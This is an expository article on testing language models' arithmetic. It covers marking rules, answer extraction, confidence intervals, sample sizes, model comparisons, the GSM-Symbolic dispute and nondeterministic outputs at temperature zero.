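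The two kinds of test support different claims. "GPT-5.5 multiplies six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time" is a claim about a model and must be tested without tools. "This chat product gives the right total on an invoice 95% of the time" is a claim about a product and should be tested with the product's normal tools. The product claim must also include the date and settings, because the company can add or remove a code interpreter without changing the model.

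## Marking the answers

A program usually marks the replies, because comparing thousands of long numbers by eye is slow and unreliable. The program needs the right answer to every problem, a rule for finding the model's answer in the reply, and a rule for comparing the two. A mistake in any of these can change the score even when the replies are the same.

### The answer key

The answer key must be calculated with exact arithmetic. note.nkmk.me's *Integer (int) has no max limit in Python 3* explains that Python's whole numbers have no maximum size. By default, though, Python won't convert a number of more than 4,300 digits to text. Most spreadsheets round long results, and so do ordinary JavaScript numbers, which spoiled Anand's key. JavaScript also has an exact type of whole number, described in V8's *BigInt*, a guide from the developers of Chrome's JavaScript engine. For decimals, the tester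 can calculate in whole hundredths or thousandths and put the decimal point back afterwards.

A second method should confirm the key. Dividing a product by one operand must give the other with no remainder, and subtracting one operand from a sum must give the other. This check has to use exact arithmetic too. In ordinary JavaScript numbers, dividing Anand's rounded key for the nine-digit product by 123,456,789 gives exactly 987,654,321, so the check misses the error. A digit-sum check would also miss it, because the key is off by 9 and digit sums can't reveal errors that are multiples of 9.

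### Finding the number in the reply

A model might write the product of 4,827 and 6,391 as 30849357, 30,849,357, 30 849 357, 30.849.357 or 3.0849357 × 10⁷. A marking program that expects only one of these forms will reject correct answers.

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 250 school word problems in eleven languages and found that marking errors can lower scores considerably. They started with a widely used marking program that deletes commas and treats a dot as a decimal point. It turns 2.000, which means two thousand in several European languages, into 2, and it would turn 30.849.357 into 357. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French. Accepting French number formats raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added 8.4 more. Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it often wrote Bengali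 digits that the program couldn't read. With both the marking and the questions corrected, it scored 91.2%.

Ready-made answer checkers have similar problems. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers on correct answers rewritten without changing their value, for example by adding a full stop. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's false rejections. One checker accepted every answer in scientific notation, while two others accepted none.

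Xin also found a checker that accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, although whole-number arithmetic needs no tolerance. It passed every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. For 4,827 × 6,391, it would accept more than 6,000 different wrong answers.

Checkers that follow fixed rules reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that at least 99% of the answers they accept on mathematics problems are right, but that on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. A tester with limited time should therefore read the replies marked wrong first. It also helps to try the checker on a dozen invented replies before the test, including a correct answer followed by a full stop, a correct answer with spaces and an answer that is off by one.

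### Strict and lenient rules

Under a strict rule, the reply has to end with one number in a set format, such as "Answer:" followed by a whole number, and the marker ignores everything before it. Bie and colleagues used a lenient rule for their long additions. Their program removed all commas from the reply and counted it as correct if any number in it exactly matched the correct sum. The table applies both rules to possible replies to 4,827 × 6,391. The strict rule in the table allows commas or spaces between groups of three digits.

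| Reply | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: 30,849,357. | right | right |
| It comes to 30849357. | no answer found | right |
| Answer: 30 849 357 | right | wrong |
| I got 30849357, but that looks wrong. Answer: 30849375 | wrong | right |
| Answer: 3.0849357 × 10⁷ | no answer found | wrong |

Bie and colleagues give a similar example, in which "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counts as correct when the sum is 1234. They wanted to show that models fail at long additions, and lenient marking makes that conclusion safer. They also asked the models for just the answer, so few replies should have contained several numbers.

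The lenient rule is less suitable when the model writes out its working. The model may reach the right product and then change it to a wrong one, and a user would take the last number as the answer. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) lists this as an error type. A short answer, such as 56 for 7 × 8, could also easily appear by chance in a page of working.

A strict rule partly tests whether the model follows the format rather than whether it can do arithmetic. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes a compromise. Its program looks first for an explicit final answer, then for less definite phrases such as "answer is", and takes an unmarked number only as a last resort. A tester could use the strict score as the main result and report the lenient score beside it to show how much the result depends on the rule.

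A model given a bare prompt such as "4827 × 6391 =" may continue with another problem after giving its answer, so the marker should take the first number, not the last.

### Replies with no usable answer

Some replies have no readable answer because the model refuses, stops in the middle of its working or repeats the same text until it runs out of tokens. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts these replies as incorrect, while *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out. If a model gives 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 unreadable replies, it scores 80% by the first method and 89% by the second.

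Leaving out replies with no extracted answer made little difference in that 2025 study, where a hand check of 500 replies found that the program had extracted an answer from 98.7%. The effect could be much larger in a test of long multiplication. If a model ran out of room on every hard problem, its score would cover only the easier ones, and it would look better than a model that tried the hard problems and sometimes failed.

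It is better to count refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable answers as not correct in the main score, and to report the number of each. If a request failed because of a connection error, the tester should repeat it instead. Before looking for a number in a reply, the marker should check why the model stopped. A reply cut off after the first partial product of 4,827 × 6,391 ends with 28,962,000, which a program could mistake for the answer.

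### Exact match and partial credit

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "golden standard" but also measures the share of correct digits and the difference in length. Two other measures also capture how close a wrong answer is. Edit distance is the smallest number of digits to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and relative error is the size of the mistake divided by the right answer. The table compares four wrong answers to 4,827 × 6,391 (correct answer 30,849,357), with digits lined up from the right.

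| Answer | Digits correct | Edit distance | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,849,358 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.000003% |
| 70,849,357 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 130% |
| 3,084,935 | 0 of 8 | 1 | 90% |
| 30,850,000 | 3 of 8 | 5 | 0.002% |

The measures rank answers differently. Someone estimating a cost would prefer 30,850,000 to 70,849,357, although the first has fewer correct digits. *Number Cookbook* has a more extreme example, in which 8 of 13 digits are correct but the answer is about 74 times too small.

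Partial measures, such as edit distance, are more useful for finding out what went wrong. Bie and colleagues plotted the edit distances of wrong sums of 40 to 80 digits. Most models showed one peak at small distances, mostly from missed or extra carries, and another at large distances, where the model had shifted an operand.

### Near misses in multiplication

Bolton and colleagues used both kinds of marking in their October 2026 test of five small open models. Their 16,991 problems include every product of one digit by one (81), one by two (810) and two by two (8,100). The rest are random samples: 3,000 products of two digits by three, 1,000 of two by four, 3,000 of three by three and 1,000 of three by four. An answer could contain commas, but every digit had to be right.

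The table shows the exact-match scores and how often a wrong tens digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one. A random wrong digit would have the same parity four times in nine, or 44.4% of the time.

| Model | Exact match | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
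| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The overall scores depend on the mix of problem sizes, since more than half of the problems have at most two digits in each operand. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of those right but only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers.

When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. The parity result helps explain this. If the model writes 3,476 for 48 × 72, which is 3,456, the tens digit is off by two, so its parity is still right, and the answer is off by 0.6%. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where a wrong digit changes the answer more, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits, respectively, were off by one. Exact match would have shown only that the larger Qwen3.5 model scored lower than the smaller one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the larger model may track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

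An error of 1.1% doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a project will cost thirty thousand dollars or three hundred thousand, but on an invoice for $30,849 it is about $339. Later steps can magnify the error. If a product that should be 30,849,357 is 1.1% too high and the next step subtracts 30,000,000, the result is about 40% too high. Near misses are therefore useful evidence about estimation, or about how a model calculates, but they don't support a claim that the model multiplies correctly.

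### Sudden or gradual progress?

The choice of measure also affects how progress looks from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was a leading example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition accuracy of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

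Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that exact match makes gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If errors in the digits are independent, a model that gets 95% of digits right gets only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of ten-digit answers right. The exact-match score would be 11% at 80% accuracy per digit, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%.

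"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of the GPT-3 family on products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. When the same outputs were marked by edit distance, counted in tokens, performance improved gradually with model size. Testing on more problems showed that even the smaller models sometimes got whole answers right. A small test can miss this, since a model with 0.1% accuracy has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems.

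Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits are not really independent. If a model gets 95% of the digits right on ten-digit answers, its exact-match accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if every wrong answer has one wrong digit, to 95%, if every wrong answer has no correct digits. The two-layer multiplication model of Bai and colleagues got 81% of digits right. If its errors were independent, it would have got 18% of eight-digit products completely right, but it got less than 1%. Accuracy per digit therefore can't replace a direct measurement of exact match.

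Berti and colleagues dispute the wider conclusion. They point out that 2724 is only one edit away from the correct answer, 9724, but is off by 7,000, so edit distance may reveal little about arithmetic. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results from the larger test sets on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks smooth. For a user, that rise is a real change in what the model can do, even if its accuracy on individual digits improved gradually.

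In a 2026 study that Berti and colleagues describe, Zhao and colleagues offer a third explanation. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition tasks, varying the random seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The share of models that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but a curve based on one model per size could show a sudden or gradual rise by chance.

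## How many problems are enough

Exact-match marking counts each reply as right or wrong, and the score is the share that are right. The same model would score a little higher or lower on a different random draw of problems. The size of this variation depends mainly on the number of problems, and scores on small tests vary more than most people expect. A model that gets 9 out of 10 sums right could plausibly have a true accuracy of 65% or 97%.

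### Each problem as a coin flip

The simplest way to measure this uncertainty is to treat each problem as the flip of a weighted coin. The model has a true accuracy, p, which is the share it would get right if asked every problem of that kind. Each answer is right with probability p, regardless of the others. This works even if the model always gives the same answer to the same problem, because its score still depends on which problems the tester draws at random.

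If x of n answers are right, the observed accuracy p̂ = x/n is an estimate of p. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 90 correct answers out of 100, the standard error (SE) is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, where p̂ is the measured accuracy, which gives a range from 84.1% to 95.9%. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true accuracy. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that scores on large tests closely follow.

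Scores on small tests don't follow it closely. For 9 out of 10, the formula gives a range of 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval avoids such results. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error for that p instead of the one for p̂. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 correct answers out of 10, the numerator is 1.092 ± 0.267 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval runs from 59.6% to 98.2%.

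| Score | Standard error | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 9.5 points | 71.4% to 108.6% | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| 90 out of 100 | 3.0 points | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 900 out of 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many problems.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited pool, so that the score measures a skill and not just performance on one list. For arithmetic, the pool really exists, because a program can keep generating new problems.

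Miller uses the normal interval, which is fine for the large benchmarks in that paper. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it fails on small ones. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the bell curve.) They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. At 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, also fell short of 95%.

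Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + right answers and 1 + wrong answers, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 9 right answers out of 10, it runs from 58.7% to 97.7%, almost the same as Wilson's. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also common, runs from 55.5% to 99.7%, which Bowyer and colleagues consider wider than necessary. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(90, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` computes the Wilson interval for 90 right answers out of 100, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation even on a large test.

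In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for tests with fewer than 15.

*WordPolo* (2026), a word-puzzle test, shows how far a small sample can mislead. It ran four models on 50 puzzles and again on 1,500. For three models, the score on the 1,500 puzzles fell within the interval from the smaller test. But Qwen 3 without reasoning solved 36% of the 50 puzzles, with an interval of 24% to 50%, and only 18% of the 1,500. A model with 18% accuracy would score 36% or higher on 50 random puzzles about once in 500 tries, so the 50 puzzles may also have suited this model unusually well. An interval accounts for chance in a random draw, but not for systematic differences between the sample and the rest.

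### Perfect scores

The normal formula is least reliable when every answer is right, because the standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time, and each time the interval would exclude any accuracy below 100%.

A better method starts from the error rate, e. A model with this error rate gets n answers right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

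e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 problems, this is close to 3/n.

| Perfect score | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 26% |
| 20 out of 20 | 14% |
| 50 out of 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 out of 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 out of 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 out of 2,995 | 0.1% |

For 10 correct answers out of 10, the Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 28% on the error rate. This is slightly higher than the limit above because the Wilson interval allows for missing the true rate on either side, while the limit above allows for missing it on only one.

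To show that a model multiplies three-digit numbers correctly at least 99% of the time, a tester therefore needs 299 right answers in a row. Even a model with 99.5% accuracy would pass this test only 22% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would pass 74% of the time. A larger test can support the same claim with one wrong answer in 473 problems, or two in 628. The tester has to choose the number of problems beforehand, because adding problems after each failure until the result looks good enough will pass too many weak models.

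The same calculation applies to the scores of 35 out of 35 in sanand0's test, which asked seven multiplication problems five times each. A model that can solve a problem once can probably solve it again, so the repeats add little information about other problems. Counted as seven problems, a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to 35%, compared with 8% for 35 independent problems. The 35% limit also assumes that the problems are a random sample, but sanand0 chose them by hand, so the score doesn't set any limit on the error rate for multiplication in general.

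### Answers that belong together

The coin-flip model assumes that the result on one question doesn't help predict the result on the next. This assumption fails when a test contains groups of related questions, which statisticians call clusters. An arithmetic test has clusters if it asks for the same product in several wordings, in both text and an image, or several times.

Suppose a tester draws 100 pairs of numbers and asks for each product in five wordings. The model gets all five right for 90 of the pairs and all five wrong for the other 10. With 500 answers, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But the wordings made no difference, so the test contains only 100 independent results, and the correct standard error is 3 points.

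Usually the answers in a cluster agree only partly. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error covers the whole range, from full agreement to none:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different answers within the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If answers in the same cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

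The correction for clustering can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. In small tests, even the clustered standard error can be too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own accuracy produced intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should.

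Repeating each problem can still make a score more precise if the tester averages the repeats and treats each average as one result. This reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which problems the tester drew. Miller gives an example in which the model's probability of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. In this example, repeats can never cut the variance by more than two-thirds, and reducing it further requires adding new problems.

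Lowering the temperature is no substitute for more problems either. If the model used to get a true/false question right 60% of the time, it always gets it right at a temperature of zero, and if it used to get it right 40% of the time, it always gets it wrong. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but its accuracy varies more from question to question, and in Miller's example that variance triples. Miller advises changing the temperature only to study the model at the new temperature.

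### Comparing two models

Suppose one model multiplies correctly 95% of the time and another 90%. The number of problems needed to tell them apart depends on the acceptable levels of two risks: declaring a difference when there is none, and missing a real one. Testers usually limit the first risk to 5%. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the test's power, and 80% is a common target.

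If each model gets its own random problems, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 reflects the 5% limit and 0.84 the 80% power. For 95% and 90%, this is 7.84 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 problems per model. With only 100 each, the test would detect the difference about a quarter of the time. Telling 95% from 94% takes more than 8,000 per model.

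Giving both models the same problems usually reduces the number needed, because the difficulty of each problem affects both and partly cancels out. The reduction depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are unrelated, the test still needs about 430 problems. It needs about 310 if the weaker model also misses half of the problems the better one misses, and about 150 if it misses all of them.

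McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two models on the same problems. It uses only the problems that exactly one of the models got right. For example, if model A alone is right on 16 of 300 problems and model B alone on 4, the test compares the 16 with the 4 and leaves out the other 280.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 269 | 16 |
| A wrong | 4 | 11 |

A scores 95% and B 91%. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to favour A or B. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then come up 1.2% of the time. This is the p-value, and by convention a result below 5% counts as statistically significant. Comparing only the two totals, without considering which problems each model got right, gives a p-value of 5.4%. Publishing the result for every problem lets readers run the stronger test.

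Miller also recommends paired comparison and gives a general formula for planning the number of questions. In one worked example, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes a moderate correlation between the two models' scores and no randomness in the answers, so it is only a rough guide for arithmetic tests. Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian method for small paired tests, but Arawjo finds that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

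### Comparing many models

Ranking nine models means comparing 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and the tester accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm on each pair, an average of about two pairs would seem to differ, so the tester needs a stricter threshold.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applies such a correction to a published ranking of nine models from 2024 or earlier by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. It uses Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To be significant, the smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Once one p-value misses its threshold, it and all the larger ones count as not significant. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude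 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

These three gaps failed only because of the correction. Taken alone, each has a p-value of roughly 2% to 3%, which would pass the usual threshold. Chandrahas also had only the total scores, not the answers to individual questions, and so couldn't run a paired test, which might have confirmed some of the gaps. Three out of eight is therefore best read as an upper limit. That is still striking for a test with 14,000 questions, when many arithmetic tests have a few hundred. In Mohsenvand's test of October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of 220 problems right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 216, which is no evidence that either is better.

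### Patterns in a grid

Accuracy depends on the length of both numbers, so testers often show results in a grid, with the number of digits in one operand across the top and the number in the other down the side. If each operand has one to ten digits, the grid has 100 cells. Five problems per cell makes 500 in total, which seems like plenty.

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% in every cell. On average, about 33% of cells will show a perfect score and about 6% will show two or fewer right out of five. A reader will probably see a pattern, such as a weakness at seven digits by four, and may even explain it in terms of tokens, although the differences between cells are due to chance.

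Twenty problems per cell are better but still not many. GPT-6.1 Sol got 18 of Mohsenvand's 20 sums of 300-digit numbers right and 19 of the 20 sums of 1,000-digit numbers. The Wilson intervals are 70% to 97% and 76% to 99%, so the results don't suggest that the model is more accurate on longer sums. But Gemini 4 Argon got only 9 of the 20 1,000-digit sums right, and if the two models were equally accurate at that length, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 800 comparisons.

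*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two languages spoken in Namibia and Angola, handles small groups of items by specifying in advance how each score will be used. The main score uses all 180 items in a hidden test set. Scores for individual language features are based on about nine items each, so the plan uses them only as hints about where a system goes wrong and reports each with an uncertainty interval and a warning.

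An arithmetic tester can also combine cells. Balter and colleagues fitted one curve to all their multiplication results, so every problem helped to estimate the same two parameters. A pattern that recurs across many cells is more believable than one odd cell. Bie and colleagues had 100 additions at each length, which leaves a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so a single bump in GPT-5's results would be weak evidence. But the bumps came repeatedly at multiples of three digits. If a pattern appears only once, the tester can draw a few hundred new problems for that cell and see whether it's still there.

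### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

A well-known argument about mathematics in language models depended partly on these calculations. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 variants of each problem, or 5,000 in total, and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the variants than on the originals. The researchers suggested that the originals might have been in the training data, and hypothesised that current models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

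The set of originals is the weak point because it has only 100 problems. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B solved 87% of the originals and 79.1% of the variants. The 95% Wilson interval for 87 out of 100 runs from 79.0% to 92.2%, which just includes 79.1%.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a re-analysis on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, applied the coin-flip model to all 25 language models. Three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The re-analysis found weak evidence of a general decline when it looked at unrelated models together in groups of seven.

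The re-analysis also found another possible cause of the decline, which is that the variants often used larger numbers than the originals. In one problem, the total number of toys was originally 62, but the template drew it from 100 to 500. Based on separate addition tests, the re-analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is about three quarters the size of the 5.9-point drop in the model's overall score. One template can't establish how much of the overall drop was due to arithmetic, but addition errors may have lowered scores on a test meant to measure reasoning.

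Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had compared the scores on the 50 sets of variants with the original score and found significant differences for most of the models they plotted. For Gemma 2 9B, the drop is about 19 standard errors by this method, because it treats the original score of 87% as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in the score on the 100 original questions reduces the drop to just under two standard errors. They conceded that their results would not be significant under the re-analysis's assumptions, but they rejected the coin-flip model. They argued that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so any variation is a sign of trouble. As an example of a score that doesn't depend on chance, they described a pupil who can do every primary-school question and no secondary-school ones, and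 so always scores 50% on a test with ten of each.

This is a fair objection to treating all problems as equally hard. The objection is much less convincing when the numbers also change, since a model may understand a problem and still make an arithmetic mistake. It also doesn't make 100 problems a precise measure of how well a model solves problems of this kind.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) avoided the disagreement by rerunning 20 of the open models and using a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, so that each original is compared with its own variants. Eight models changed significantly when considered one at a time, but only Phi-2 did after Holm's correction. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and accounting for this removed the significant drop in four of the eight.

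The table compares the percentages from the two studies for five models.

| Model | Originals, 2024 | Variants, 2024 | Originals, 2026 | Variants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |

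Gemma 7B's large drop disappeared in the second study, and Llama 3 8B's gain became a loss. In the original results, each of these models has the same variant score and standard deviation as its instruction-tuned version, so someone probably copied the figures into the wrong rows. Significance tests can't detect this kind of mistake, and these are two of the four models for which the first re-analysis found a significant difference.

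Phi-2's drop is real, but arithmetic errors may explain it. When Długosz and colleagues asked Phi-2 for a short Python program instead of a worked answer, and ran the program themselves, it did slightly better on the variants than on the originals.

The lack of significant results doesn't show that the other models were unaffected. If a model's accuracy fell from 85% to 80%, a coin-flip comparison with 100 originals would detect the drop less than a third of the time. In the 2026 run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but these declines are far from independent evidence because all 20 models answered the same originals. If those originals happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants.

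Some later models also do worse on altered problems. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote GSM8K problems and reports p-values for five models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. Before the rewritten problems were filtered, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, and four of the five drops were individually significant. Only the drop for Llama 3.1 405B would remain significant after Holm's correction. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points, and all five drops would remain significant after the correction. Chance can't explain drops that large, though the rewritten problems may simply be harder.

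Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as a price from last year. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and the re-analysis on ICLR Blogposts confirmed that the drop was significant for every model, but what the drop means is disputed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 945 new remarks. A second AI model judged only 117 of them to be irrelevant, so it may have been reasonable for the models to take the others into account. On the problems with those 117 remarks, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but a test this small could easily have missed a real drop of a few points.

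## Asking the same question many times

Asking more problems makes a model's average score more precise, but a tester has to repeat the same prompt to find out whether the model would give the same answer again. A tester limited to 500 replies could ask 500 problems once each to get a more precise average, or 5 problems 100 times each to see how much the answers to each problem vary.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

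When a model gives different answers to the same question, the main cause is usually the random choice of tokens at temperatures above zero. Testers can't always turn this randomness off. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models keep their default temperature and don't accept a setting of zero.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting and found distinct replies in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new reply.

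In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation at temperature zero to the way servers group requests. Computers running a model round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the long sums inside the model, so a user's result can depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines found that a server given exactly the same batch produces the same result every time, which contradicts the common explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

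At a temperature of zero, such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. A shift of 0.002 can reverse the order of two tokens with scores of 2.000 and 1.999, but not of two with scores of 2 and 1. If the order reverses, the model picks a different token, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the server's routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased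 the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

When a model answers at once, repeated runs have few chances to diverge, because an eight-digit product takes only a few tokens. Pages of working give them thousands of chances, and *M-GATE* observes that repeated runs at fixed settings vary most for reasoning models. Runs can differ in their text and still reach the same result. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the same program per experiment at temperature zero, and every version was correct. Similarly, a model can work out the partial products of 4,827 × 6,391 in a different order and still get 30,849,357.

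*PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues, who ran five models on eight tasks with settings intended to remove chance. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs, though *M-GATE* reports that the usual shift is a few points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and types of processor and found that numerical differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. These differences should therefore rarely change the answers of a model that is nearly certain of every digit.

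A company can also change the model behind a name. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing *Humanity's First Exam*, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers noticed and left the older model out of their results. A tester who missed such a change would publish one model's scores under another's name.

Open models raise a similar problem because many companies host them. Two hosts may use different processors or software, which can change the numerical results, and one may run a compressed copy with less precise parameters. Repeats collected over several months or from several hosts can vary for these reasons as well as by chance. To measure only the variation due to chance, a tester should collect all the repeats from one host within a short period and record the exact model version.

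### Average accuracy and consistency

Suppose three models each get 80% of a large pool of multiplication problems right on average:

- Model A always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the other 20%.
- Model B has an 80% chance of solving any problem, each time it tries.
- Model C always solves 70% of the problems, solves another 20% half the time and never solves the remaining 10%.

If a tester asks each problem once, all three models will score around 80%, and the tester won't be able to tell them apart. The difference matters in use, because someone who knows which problems Model A can solve can rely on it for those, whereas any answer from Model B could be wrong.

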